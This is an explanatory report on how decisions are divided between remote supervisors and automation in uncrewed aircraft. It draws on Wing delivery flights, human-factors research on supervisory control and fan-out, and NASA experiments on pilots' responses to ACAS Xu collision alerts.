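# Who decides in uncrewed aircraft: collaborative and fully autonomous decisions when the operator is not on board

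## Uncrewed aircraft, off-board supervisors and the question of who decides

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board. Uncrewed aircraft range from delivery drones that weigh about five kilograms to air taxis that carry passengers. On almost all flights, a person, usually in a room on the ground, still watches and can step in. This person is called an off-board supervisor, or simply a supervisor, whatever their job title. A supervisor who is legally or practically responsible for flying a particular aircraft is its remote pilot. Even the remote pilot of a delivery drone does little steering. Their work is called supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and limits and a computer does the moment-to-moment flying.

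Are decisions in such flights moving toward a partnership between person and computer, or toward the computer alone? Engineers have to build for one or the other, and regulators have to write rules that fit. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the US rule for routine flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the aircraft, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026.

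### One delivery flight

Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, plans up to 75 launch sites in car parks around Houston, each with up to 24 aircraft and up to 400 deliveries a day. The *Final Environmental Assessment for Wing Aviation, LLC Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2026), which Wing prepared under the supervision of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a typical flight phase by phase. That description covers heights, speeds and software but doesn't mention a pilot, so details of the human role have to come from other sources.

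The first decision is whether to launch. Each day every aircraft hovers about six feet up for roughly a minute and exercises its systems, and the software assigns it a delivery only after it completes these checks. Wing (2021) described more automatic checks before take-off that keep a faulty aircraft on the ground. Wing's pilots also have a say, since they train to make safety decisions about local weather and air traffic (Wing, *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver*).

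Wing's software then assigns the mission, plots the route to the customer and back, and separates it from other flights, all before take-off. Wing says the software uses local weather data, maps of terrain and airspace, and the activity of other drones. It can also avoid schools and nurseries at certain times of day because staff have marked those places in the system. The aircraft climbs to between 150 and 300 feet and cruises at 59 miles an hour.

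A drone may have to avoid other traffic. Near Dallas, where Wing shares the sky with a rival, Flytrex, the two companies' systems exchange flight plans and adjust routes before a conflict arises, with no human coordination, DroneDJ (2026) reported. Crewed aircraft do not file plans with drone companies, so Wing's drones pick up the position signals that many of those aircraft broadcast and keep away from them. Amazon says that cameras on its MK30 drone help determine whether an evasive manoeuvre is necessary. Finding other aircraft and keeping clear of them without relying on a pilot's eyes is called detect and avoid.

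Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a profile in MIT Technology Review, describes Trevor Wischnewsky, a Flytrex remote pilot who watches up to ten drones at once. On one flight, the wind picked up seconds after take-off, and Wischnewsky intervened and brought the drone back.

At the customer's address, the aircraft descends to 23 feet, hovers for about 30 seconds and lowers the package on a line. If it cannot complete the drop, it can abandon the delivery and fly home. A reporter who watched a demonstration in 2023 for FLYING's *How It's Delivered* learned that if somebody pulls on the line, the aircraft releases both the line and the package and leaves.

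Most flights never need the last decision on the list. If a Wing drone cannot get home, it makes a slow, controlled landing away from its base. Its software aims for trees or fields, where people and traffic are less likely, and staff then collect it. Amazon's MK30 carries a separate computer that monitors the main flight controller and, if it detects something wrong, can switch to a backup and start the return home by itself.

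The FLYING reporter found that the supervisors, the pilots responsible for the flights, sat in another suburb about an hour's drive from the launch site, watching dots on a screen. By May 2026, one pilot could supervise up to 32 aircraft under Wing's US air-carrier approval, according to Raju's slides, *Wing Drone Delivery* (2026).

### Three kinds of decision

A *collaborative decision* is one to which person and machine both contribute before it takes effect. Wischnewsky's recall was collaborative because sensors supplied the information and a human judged that the flight should end. In a *supervised automatic decision*, the machine decides and acts alone, but a person can still stop or change the outcome in time. Wing's routing is supervised as long as a pilot can hold or recall the aircraft. In a *fully autonomous decision*, the machine decides and acts with no person able to change the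 decision in time. Releasing the line is a clear example, because the package would be on the ground before a pilot an hour's drive away could make sense of anything odd on the screen.

The second and third kinds differ in how much time a person has to object, not in how sophisticated the software is. Letting go of a line when somebody tugs it takes very simple automation, but it happens too quickly for a person to intervene. Planning hundreds of routes across a city is much harder, yet a person has minutes to object. The table applies the definitions to the six decisions of the delivery flight.

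| Decision | Kind, in ordinary conditions | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Collaborative, where the pilot's view of the weather and the aircraft's self-test must both be favourable | Software that opens and closes a site for weather by itself |
| Route | Supervised automatic | A requirement that a pilot approve each route |
| Avoiding traffic | Supervised automatic when software adjusts routes well ahead; fully autonomous in a last-second manoeuvre | The distance at which sensors pick up the other aircraft |
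| Turning back for weather | Collaborative | An automatic return at a set wind speed |
| Aborting a drop | Fully autonomous when somebody pulls the line | A pause long enough for a pilot to respond |
| Emergency landing | Supervised automatic while the pilot can still reach the aircraft | Loss of the radio connection, which makes it fully autonomous |

One flight can therefore contain all three. For a decision to be supervised, a person with the authority to intervene must also notice, understand and act in time, and a person watching 32 aircraft has less time for each. People shaped even the fully autonomous decisions, since somebody at Wing chose fields over roads as landing places. But they made that choice for every flight at once, perhaps months earlier, without seeing the particular field or who was standing in it.

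Engineers and military writers often describe these arrangements in terms of a loop. In Marchbank's *The unseen hand*, Mitchell Bannink, an airline first officer and chief remote pilot at the University of Adelaide, explains the terms. When a human is *in the loop*, a person makes or approves decisions throughout the flight. When a human is *on the loop*, the machine acts without prior approval, but the person can take over. When the human is *out of the loop*, the aircraft completes its task and reports afterwards. Cummings and Thornburg's *Paying Attention to the Man behind the Curtain* also uses "on the loop" for supervisory control, as opposed to constant, direct control. Applied to a single decision, the three phrases correspond closely to collaborative, supervised automatic and fully autonomous. But people usually apply them to whole operations, and one operation can involve all three.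 In the Wing flight, a human is in the loop for the weather, on the loop for the route and out of the loop when a child grabs the line.

Academic terms are no tidier. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compares ten overlapping concepts, including human-machine collaboration, human-machine teaming and human-autonomy teaming, and grades each as low, medium or high in collaboration and autonomy. These grades suit a survey of a research field, but they can't be used to determine whether anyone could have stopped a given drone from landing where it did.

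### What changes when the person is on the ground

A pilot in a cockpit gets much information without looking for it. Alan Hobbs, who studies human factors at NASA's Ames Research Center and at San Jose State University, told Marchbank that a remote pilot may not know that the aircraft is in turbulence, heavy rain or hail, and cannot smell smoke or feel the airframe shake. Bannink gave the example of the rush of wind by which a pilot can tell that the aircraft is diving. A supervisor on the ground can learn of the dive only from instruments. Designers usually respond by adding automation, which the supervisor then has to rely on.

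Everything the supervisor knows arrives over the *command link*, the radio or network connection that also carries instructions to the aircraft. The link adds delay in both directions, so the supervisor sees slightly outdated information and the aircraft receives instructions slightly late. This delay hardly matters for a change of route, but in a close encounter with another aircraft it can turn a supervised decision into a fully autonomous one.

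The link can also fail altogether, a condition called *lost link*, and the aircraft must then act without the supervisor. NASA researchers Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues (2022) wrote that losing the link makes the vehicle autonomous. Amazon planned for this on the MK27, a predecessor of its present drone. An operator could recall the aircraft, but if the link was lost, the drone would keep clear of other aircraft and land safely without any operator, according to a letter quoted by Urban Air Mobility News. Because no radio link is perfect, as Hobbs points out, designers must build some capacity for fully autonomous decisions into any aircraft that flies out of sight, even one that they intend a person to control at every step.

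An uncrewed aircraft can be in danger when its pilot loses control of it but the link stays up. Marchbank, drawing on a US Air Force investigation, describes the crash of a Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft with a programmed procedure for returning to base. In August 2021 a ground workstation locked up during the flight, leaving the remote pilot as cut off as if the link had been lost. The pilot did not cut the link, so the aircraft did not descend as it would have without one. It came back too high, missed the runway and crashed.

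Hobbs, Cardoza and Null (2021), in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, add two challenges that have no close counterpart in a cockpit. One is the transfer of control in flight. A remote pilot can hand the aircraft to a colleague on another continent and go home, and the colleague may then lack information they did not think to ask for. The other is flight termination, which means deliberately ending a flight, even if that destroys the aircraft.

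Another difference is that a supervisor who terminates a flight will survive the crash. The life of a pilot on board depends on keeping the aircraft flying. The supervisor has professional, legal and presumably moral reasons to do so, but is not in physical danger. This may dull the supervisor's attention during a quiet shift, but it may also make it easier to crash a foam drone into a tree before it reaches a busy road. On a pilotless air taxi, the passengers would have the most to lose, but they would have no controls.

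Training also has to change. In the National Academies' *Considerations for a Remote Pilot in Command* (2018), Kurt Carraway, a former Global Hawk instructor, described how his unit spent much more time teaching the aircraft's logic than teaching landings, because the aircraft landed itself. A remote pilot who did not know how the aircraft would respond to a failure could not anticipate what it would do next. Carraway also expected situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next, to deteriorate as automation increased.

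### "Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?"

Carraway was speaking at a two-day workshop that the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held in Washington in January 2018. NASA sponsored it, and about 75 people took part. Jay Shively, who managed NASA's work on detect and avoid, set out the agency's goals for the meeting. In the same talk, he called the rush to "automate everything we can" a "potentially troubling trend", according to the National Academies' *Introduction* (2018).

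The National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) gives the steering committee's answer to the question that heads this part, which was also the title of one session. Successful systems would combine human and computer as a team "instead of simply replacing humans with automation". The computer would calculate and search, and the person would reason from incomplete evidence and improvise. This was expert opinion, and it came from fewer independent sources than it might seem. Mary (Missy) Cummings, an engineering professor who presented the session, sat on the committee, and its statement repeats almost word for word a passage in her *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014), so the case has to rest on her argument.

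Cummings starts from an older scheme by Jens Rasmussen, which sorts human behaviour into skills, rules and knowledge, and adds expertise at the top. Her examples come from flying:

- *Skills* keep the aircraft on its heading, altitude and speed. The pilot compares the actual state with the intended one and corrects the difference.
- *Rules* come in when, say, an engine warning lights up and the pilot must find the right procedure and follow it.
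- *Knowledge* is what the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 drew on in 2009, when the engines failed and the choice lay between a nearby airport and the Hudson River.
- *Expertise* comes from using knowledge under very different conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many failures has more of it than one with the same hours and no failures.

Uncertainty typically rises along this scale, and according to Cummings, it makes tasks hard to automate. A skill has a built-in feedback loop, so a computer with reliable sensors can perform it better than a person, and without getting tired. Rule-based tasks might also be automated, but a route planner can weigh only the variables that its designers thought of. Further up the scale, there may be no best answer to compute, so a person has to use judgement. Even there, Cummings wants people and computers to work together. As Flight 1549 came down, the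 Airbus's computers trimmed the aircraft and calculated the ideal glide speed while the captain handled the river landing.

Wing's emergency landings do not fit neatly on the scale. Like the captain over New York, Wing's software has to choose where to put down a crippled aircraft, but it follows a rule about trees and fields. Wing's engineers could use this rule instead of reproducing the captain's judgement because they made the aircraft so light that a poor choice of field would seldom be a disaster. The scale ranks tasks as people meet them, but a designer can sometimes make a task easier, and so move it down the scale, by changing the aircraft or where it flies. This is much harder with passengers on board.

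Cummings's evidence on machine vision is more dated than the rest. She showed the workshop how a few strips of tape could make a computer read a stop sign as a speed limit, and how changing one pixel could alter what a system recognised. She concluded in 2018 that such techniques were too "brittle" for systems that must be certifiably safe. Her 2014 paper had cited an image recogniser with 15.8 per cent accuracy as a recent breakthrough. Amazon now flies drones whose perception software uses machine learning to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. Her broader point, that a machine decides no better than it senses, does not depend on how advanced the technology is.

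Her other warning was about "levels of automation". The best-known list has ten, which her 2014 paper reprints. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it, and at level 10 the computer ignores the human. Cummings told the workshop that her engineering students take such lists literally: tell them that there is a level five, and they will design to level five. A real mission has several levels at once, which differ by task and by phase of flight. (Regulators have since drawn up schemes of their own.)

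The same objection applies to any single "trend". By number of decisions, delivery drones are already overwhelmingly automatic, since software plans every route and pilots recall few flights. Weighting decisions by their consequences could give a quite different result, because one recall in a rising wind may matter more than a thousand uneventful routes. An operator can also automate routing completely and leave every weather decision to a pilot, and an average of the two would describe neither. It is more useful to ask of each decision who contributes to it, who could still stop it, and how long that person has to do so.

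The National Academies' *Final Thoughts* (2018) reports that the workshop did not settle when automation makes matters worse, and that participants suspected some answers would come only from experiments. Several kinds of evidence now bear on the question. Theory can put limits on what a supervisor has time to do. Controlled experiments compare ways of dividing the same decision, and simulations test how one person copes with several aircraft. Civil fleets and military forces show which decisions operators hand over in practice, though much of what outsiders know comes from the operators themselves. Accident investigators reconstruct the handover in far more detail, but only for flights that went wrong. Aviation rules specify what a person must still be responsible for, and surveys record how much of that responsibility passengers and aviation professionals would be willing to give up.

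## What a supervisor on the ground can add in theory

For decades, psychologists and engineers have modelled parts of what it takes to notice a problem, understand it and act in time, first for industrial control rooms and later for people in charge of several robots. Their models cover time, attention and the number of machines per person, and together they allow a rough estimate of how much a supervisor can add.

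### The time budget

Responding to a failure means detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. A review by MITRE, a US research organisation, takes this division from work that Curry and Gai published in 1976. With the delay of the command link added, a supervisor can change the outcome only if

*time to notice + link delay in both directions + time to decide + time to act < time the event allows*

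Acting here includes entering the command and the aircraft's own manoeuvre.

Suppose a delivery drone cruising at 59 miles an hour meets a light aircraft flying straight at it at about 140. They close at roughly 90 metres per second, so if the drone's sensors detect the other aircraft at one kilometre, about 11 seconds remain. Suppose also that the supervisor takes three seconds to notice the alert, five to decide and two to enter a command, that the link adds one second, and that the drone needs four to move clear. These illustrative times total 15 seconds, about four more than are available, and a link with no delay would save only one second.

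Better sensors would help more. At this closing speed, the gap shrinks by 1,350 metres in 15 seconds, so detection at two kilometres would leave about seven seconds to spare and let a supervisor oversee the decision to manoeuvre.

By contrast, a supervisor would have time to help with a weather diversion that allows ten minutes. Even if the supervisor took ten times as long to notice, decide and enter the command, the whole response would take under two minutes, leaving time to check the weather radar and telephone someone at the launch site.

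These sums use a single figure for each step, but people's response times vary. A supervisor who takes ten seconds on average will often miss an 11-second deadline, so the useful measure is the share of responses that arrive in time. Experimenters have since timed people at several of these steps.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made a similar distinction for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that a failure lasting seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs to build. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Operators can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures of intermediate speed, they may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised until they no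 longer have to think about them.

Designers can also give the supervisor more time. Some drones can hover while a person thinks, and software can announce an action before carrying it out. In a military simulation described in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), one version of the software gave people 30 seconds to veto each arming or firing of a weapon. Such pauses work only when waiting is safe, which it isn't when another aircraft is on a collision course with the drone.

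The time a supervisor needs to decide also depends on what they knew beforehand. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor called to a drone they last looked at an hour ago has had no such preparation. They can act at once on very little information, or use part of the available time to catch up.

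### How many aircraft one person can look after

Time also runs short when several aircraft need the same person. The usual starting point is *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived from two durations. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably with nobody attending to it. *Interaction time* is how long a person then needs to get it working acceptably again. Each robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to the interaction time divided by the sum of both durations. If that share is one tenth, ten robots will keep the person fully occupied. In general,

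*fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

If each drone can fly unattended for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can supervise ten drones, which is a fan-out of ten. The person helps one drone while the other nine fly unattended.

Olsen and Goodrich acknowledged several difficulties with their measures. Their users often stepped in before a robot was in trouble, because they could see it heading for a dead end, and people who distrust a robot step in sooner. Neglect time therefore depends partly on the user. A designer can also lengthen it by making the robot slower, which may achieve nothing useful. Interaction takes more effort as robots are added, since the person has to remember what each was doing, so timings from one robot will underestimate the effort of managing ten. An observer also cannot easily tell whether someone is thinking about a robot or daydreaming.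 In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood addressed this last difficulty by measuring fan-out and the robots' active time, then calculating the interaction effort from them.

Cummings and Mitchell objected that the formula leaves out waiting. People solve complex problems one at a time, so a second aircraft may have to queue. It may also wait because nobody has noticed that it needs help. Their correction adds both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

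*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

In the illustration, an average wait of 75 seconds would halve the fan-out from ten to five.

To see how long aircraft might wait for a supervisor, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people, mostly students in officer training or serving officers, to supervise four simulated military aircraft. Three people used each of four versions of the software. One version listed the schedule as a table and another drew it as a timeline. The third added advice on relieving busy periods, and the fourth armed and fired weapons by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. On average, aircraft waited 81.5 seconds while a person worked on their problem, 35 seconds in the queue, and 263.7 seconds because the person had not noticed a problem.

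Those unnoticed problems suggest that being too busy isn't a supervisor's only limit, because Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed only when the person was doing nothing else. Typically, someone had forgotten to fire and left an aircraft circling, or had let it fly into a threat area. Allowing for the waits cut the predicted number of aircraft per person by 36 per cent when the software fired by itself, and by up to 67 per cent with other versions. The version that gave advice did badly under heavy workload, because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. The percentages could easily change in another trial, because only three people tested each version and none had operated real uncrewed aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell point out that even the corrected formula gives an upper limit and doesn't predict how many aircraft a person can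 actually control.

In the NASA presentation *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision (DRACO)*, Chancey and Politowicz (2024) answer "it depends" to the question of how many vehicles one person can handle. The studies they list range from two aircraft to 12 missiles, and they note that the delivery company Zipline has used one person for 24 drones. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) still cite this number, called fan-out, as a measure of scale, though with more than five to ten drones their pilots began simply reacting to alerts.

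### When two aircraft call at once

Fan-out is an average, so it is a poor guide to emergencies. As another illustration, suppose a supervisor has 20 aircraft, each of which needs help once every ten hours in the air, and each call takes three minutes. The supervisor would spend an average of six minutes an hour on calls, which seems easy. With a neglect time of 600 minutes, the fan-out formula gives a maximum of 201 aircraft.

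Now suppose one aircraft has called. The other 19 together produce 1.9 calls an hour, or 0.095 in three minutes. If calls arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one more during the call is

*1 − e^(−0.095) ≈ 9 per cent*

In an eight-hour shift with all 20 aircraft in the air, the supervisor would take about 16 calls. During one or two of them, a second aircraft would call and wait about a minute and a half on average. That delay does no harm if the aircraft needs a weather diversion within ten minutes, but if it has only 30 seconds, the supervisor would answer too late to help.

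| Aircraft per supervisor | Minutes per hour spent on calls | Chance of another call during a three-minute call |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4% |
| 20 | 6 | 9% |
| 32 | about 10 | 14% |
| 100 | 30 | 39% |
| 200 | 60 | 63% |

Several studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70 per cent of the time. On these figures, a supervisor would reach that limit with 140 aircraft. About half of all calls would then overlap with another, so a fleet can become too large for its supervisor to respond promptly well before the supervisor looks overworked.

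A supervisor is more likely to be available when several people share the aircraft, as in an *m:N operation*, where a small number of people (m) look after a larger number of aircraft (N). If a colleague is also free nine tenths of the time, the chance that nobody is available for a second call drops from 9 per cent to roughly 1 per cent. The colleague still has to find out what the unfamiliar aircraft is doing, which uses up some of that aircraft's time budget.

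All of this arithmetic assumes that problems on different aircraft are independent, but a storm can hit the whole fleet. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report on the future of drone computing, describes other shared causes. Many drones can congest the same radio spectrum, and drones that all need to recharge at the same docking station can set off a chain of failed missions.

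The average could stay at 0.1 calls per aircraft-hour while half of the calls came from a storm that reaches all 20 aircraft once every 20 hours. The supervisor's average workload would be the same, but more than half of all calls would coincide with another one, instead of 9 per cent. When the storm arrives, each of the 20 aircraft needs three minutes of the supervisor's time, so the last waits 57 minutes. If each has ten minutes to divert, the supervisor can deal with only three of them. Colleagues may be unable to help, because the storm is over their aircraft too.

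One instruction to the whole fleet, such as "everybody land", would turn 20 calls into a single decision. Many operators would presumably want such a command, but it must work for aircraft in different places with different battery levels, and it could send them all to the same few landing sites. If the shared cause is a network failure, every aircraft has to decide for itself at the same moment, however many supervisors are on duty.

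### Skill, attention and trust

Bainbridge's paper gives several reasons why a person with time to spare might fail to notice an aircraft in trouble. It concerns plants where a computer does the routine work and an operator is supposed to take over when something goes wrong.

Bainbridge argued that designers who regard people as unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, with little support for the person doing them. Automation also removes the easy work that kept people in practice, so their manual skills and their ability to recall how the system behaves deteriorate. Yet they are likely to have to take over in unusual situations, which call for more skill than average. The first people to supervise an automated plant could rely on years of running it by hand, but their successors would lack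 that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely require human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

Supervisors of delivery drones have few manual skills to lose. They mainly need to judge weather, diagnose faults and know what the software will do next. How often they practise these skills depends on both the software and the size of the fleet. At the call rate assumed above, a supervisor watching 20 aircraft gets two calls an hour, compared with one every ten hours for somebody watching a single aircraft. Adding aircraft gives a supervisor more practice until calls begin to overlap, but it helps much less with rare failures. A supervisor who spends 1,600 hours a year watching 20 aircraft will see a failure that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours about once in three years.

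Bainbridge cited studies by Mackworth showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Alarms can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to correct. For example, an autopilot might hold a drone on course while one motor weakens. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

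Engineers often install a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster. The supervisor therefore can't check each decision as it is made, and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be good enough to overrule a decision it was not good enough to make. Bainbridge called checking such decisions an "impossible task". For drones, the argument applies most strongly to routing and separation, where software compares many flight plans at once. It applies less to a launch decision when the supervisor can see a thundercloud that the software has missed.

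A supervisor can also lose track of the situation within a single shift, even with their skills intact. In what researchers call the *out-of-the-loop* problem, people who have been watching automation are slower or less able to take over when it fails. In a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris, an expert system (a program that gives advice based on stored rules) automated a navigation task. After the program failed, people who had a poorer grasp of the situation also took longer to decide.

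Endsley and Kiris considered several mechanisms, including loss of vigilance, complacency and changes that automation makes to the feedback people get, but their results pointed mainly to a shift from active to passive processing. Someone choosing a route has to compare the options and work out where each leads, and so comes to know the situation by doing the work. Someone who only watches the computer choose may look at the same display without doing any of that thinking.

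If people understand a situation because they are making decisions in it, they need some real decisions to make. A livelier display or shorter shifts might be enough if boredom were the only problem. Endsley and Kiris found that the loss of awareness depended on how much control people kept. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber explored intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep people involved. However, making real decisions for each of 20 drones would soon overload a supervisor.

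Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the general pattern an "automation conundrum". As designers make a system more autonomous and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is going on and less likely to be able to take over. Supervising several aircraft may add another problem, because each call interrupts monitoring of the others. Chancey and Politowicz draw on a theory that memory of a task fades while a person attends to something else. They expected longer interruptions to leave supervisors with a less accurate picture of the situation, although a good understanding of how the operation works might reduce the effect.

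Even an attentive supervisor can defer to the machine. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without question and ignore evidence against it. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tried to counter this bias in simulated search missions by having each drone's display explain what the drone was doing and why. They deliberately included mistakes, such as a drone mistaking a ball for a person and following it.

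Explanations gave people something to check, but also more to read. In an early exercise with 26 students, 83 per cent could not understand or verify all the simultaneous events. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then showed a detailed explanation only when the software's confidence was low. This reduces reading, but the supervisor would get the least help with errors the software makes with high confidence.

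Automation bias matters especially for collaborative decisions, because a supervisor who approves every launch the software recommends doesn't change the outcome. A supervisor adds something only when their errors differ from the machine's. This is hard to achieve from the ground because most of what the supervisor knows comes from the aircraft's own sensors, and a faulty altitude reading may mislead both the supervisor and the software. A separate weather radar, or a call from somebody at the launch site, can give the supervisor a reason to disagree.

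### What a supervisor is worth

These pieces can go into one sum. It is simple bookkeeping and not an established or tested model:

*value of the supervisor = (rate of events the automation mishandles × chance of a timely and correct rescue × harm avoided by each rescue) − harm from mistaken interventions*

The sum above has a precedent in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000), which sets out a way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The method weighs the misses and false alarms of each by how serious their consequences are, and accounts for how often failures happen. The sum above differs slightly because it is used to work out what a person adds to automation that is already flying the aircraft.

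All the figures in the next table are illustrative, and each row covers 100,000 flight hours.

| Situation | Events mishandled | Chance of rescue | Harm avoided per rescue | Harm from mistaken interventions | Value of supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drones, practised supervisor | 10 | 60% | $50,000 | $40,000 | $260,000 |
| Better automation, supervisor out of practice | 1 | 30% | $50,000 | $40,000 | −$25,000 |
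| Better automation, good alerts and training | 1 | 90% | $50,000 | $10,000 | $35,000 |
| Air taxis with better automation, supervisor out of practice | 1 | 30% | $10 million | $1 million | $2 million |

When better automation cuts the mishandled events from ten to one, the supervisor has fewer chances to help, and lack of practice may also halve their chance of success. Mistaken interventions need not become rarer, because a supervisor can recall a healthy aircraft however good its software is. In the second row, the supervisor therefore does more harm than good.

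Alerting, training and better interfaces can raise the chance of rescue. Bainbridge recommended alarms, simulator practice and, where possible, a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Barshi goes further, arguing in the air safety magazine HindSight (2024) that staying in the loop is easy for people who know how to work the machine, provided that its designers allow for it. Airlines put enormous effort into teaching pilots the sequence of states that their automation goes through, but Barshi concedes that pilots still don't always supervise it successfully. Bainbridge also pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems as well as particular responses.

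The third row shows how much this could help. Its supervisor is still worth having, but adds far less than the one in the first row. Training cannot raise the chance of rescue above 100 per cent, so it cannot make up for a tenfold fall in the number of events that need rescuing. That fall reduces the supervisor's value, but it also makes the operation safer for everybody under the flight path.

As automation improves, a larger share of alarms will be false unless the alarms improve too. Suppose an alarm catches nearly all of the ten mishandled events in 100,000 hours but also goes off by mistake once every 1,000 hours. About one alarm in 11 is then real. If better automation reduces the ten events to one and the alarm stays the same, only about one alarm in 100 is real, and a supervisor used to false alarms may well dismiss it.

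Overriding the automation at every alarm would be no better. Let *p* be the probability that the automation is wrong. Overriding is worthwhile only if *p* times the harm avoided exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a mistaken override. If a correct override saves $50,000 and a mistaken one costs $20,000, *p* must be above about 29 per cent. An alarm that is right one time in 11 puts *p* at only about 9 per cent, so the supervisor has to look for more evidence before acting. There is time for that in a weather diversion but not in the head-on encounter, where a supervisor who overrides on the alarm alone will usually make matters worse.

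The calculation also helps to explain why operators want each person to watch more aircraft. In the first row, the supervisor is worth $2.60 per flight hour. Employing one at $60 an hour to watch 20 aircraft costs $3 per flight hour, which is more than the supervisor is worth. With 40 aircraft the cost falls to $1.50, which is worthwhile if the chance of rescue stays above 38 per cent, but more overlapping calls will lower that chance. For the air taxis in the last row, the supervisor is worth $20 per flight hour, so an operator could justify one person for every three aircraft, even with mediocre odds of rescue.

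The sum leaves out much of what supervisors do. A supervisor who closes a launch site before a storm prevents an emergency instead of rescuing an aircraft from one. Supervisors may also talk to air traffic controllers or report faults for engineers to fix. Bainbridge expected people to remain in some automated systems because the public would not accept high risks with no human involved. Chancey and Politowicz mention that a supervisor can also be held responsible for a decision that the machine has the authority to make. This arrangement may serve the operator's legal interests better than the supervisor's.

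Models can show that a supervisor could not help, as the time budget does for the head-on encounter, but they cannot show that one would succeed when there is enough time. In the second row of the table, the supervisor breaks even at an 80 per cent chance of rescue. Whether a real person reaches that figure has to be measured, as does how often a given fleet's software goes wrong.

Mistaken interventions may be the hardest thing to measure, because nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention. When the Flytrex pilot Trevor Wischnewsky brought a drone back in a rising wind, he may have prevented a crash, or the drone may have been able to cope, in which case the recall was a mistake and a customer missed a delivery. An engineer with the flight data and a good simulator could replay the flight without the recall, but would also need to replay many flights on which the pilot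 did nothing.

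## Experiments on dividing decisions between person and machine

Researchers have timed remote pilots in simulators, given people different shares of the same decision, and counted how often they corrected the machine or wrongly overruled it. Almost none of these experiments measured how the machine performed without human supervision.

### How fast remote pilots answer a collision alert

In 2019, NASA put 16 active-duty pilots of uncrewed aircraft in a simulated ground station (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020, *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019) SC-228 WG 1.3 Results Outbrief*). Each pilot flew one simulated MQ-9, a large military drone, in four sessions of about 45 minutes. Each session included six planned encounters with approaching aircraft. The pilots also talked to an air traffic controller, answered chat messages and dealt with system faults.

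The detect-and-avoid software, ACAS Xu, gave two main kinds of alert. A caution showed which headings and altitudes to avoid, and the pilot chose a manoeuvre and agreed it with the controller. A resolution advisory specified a manoeuvre, such as a left turn, which the pilot had to send to the aircraft within five seconds.

Pilots took about 17 seconds on average to send a first command after a caution. When the other aircraft did not broadcast its position and the drone had to find it by radar, the average was about 13 seconds, but this excludes the slowest responses. It includes only pilots who manoeuvred during the caution, which lasted about 16 seconds in these encounters. In 37 of 65 cases, the caution turned into an advisory before the pilot manoeuvred.

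Pilots answered the first advisory of an encounter in 2.9 seconds on average, and 97 per cent of these responses met the five-second limit. They were this fast because the software had already filled in the manoeuvre and they only had to click "Send". In an earlier engineering analysis without this feature, pilots took about 7.4 seconds for a turn, 4.5 for a climb or descent, and 9.1 for both at once.

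The head-on encounter in the previous section left the person about six seconds. Going by these times, an average pilot could click on a prepared manoeuvre with about three seconds to spare, but would be too late entering a turn by hand. The person can therefore approve the decision in time only if the computer has already made most of it.

It is doubtful that pilots can exercise much judgement in 2.9 seconds. They followed the first turn advisory in about 90 per cent of cases or more. They followed only 51 per cent of later heading changes, mostly because they were already turning the right way and saw no need for a new heading.

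Pilots failed to keep the required separation in about 5 per cent of the planned caution encounters with aircraft that broadcast their position, and in 35 per cent of those with aircraft visible only to radar. *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2020) concluded that fast responses to advisories kept these losses of separation mild. In six of the nine losses involving broadcasting aircraft, the display had wrongly marked a climb or descent as safe, and the pilots had no independent source that would have revealed the error. In the other three, one pilot chose an ineffective manoeuvre, one returned to course too soon, and one spent too long coordinating on a busy radio frequency.

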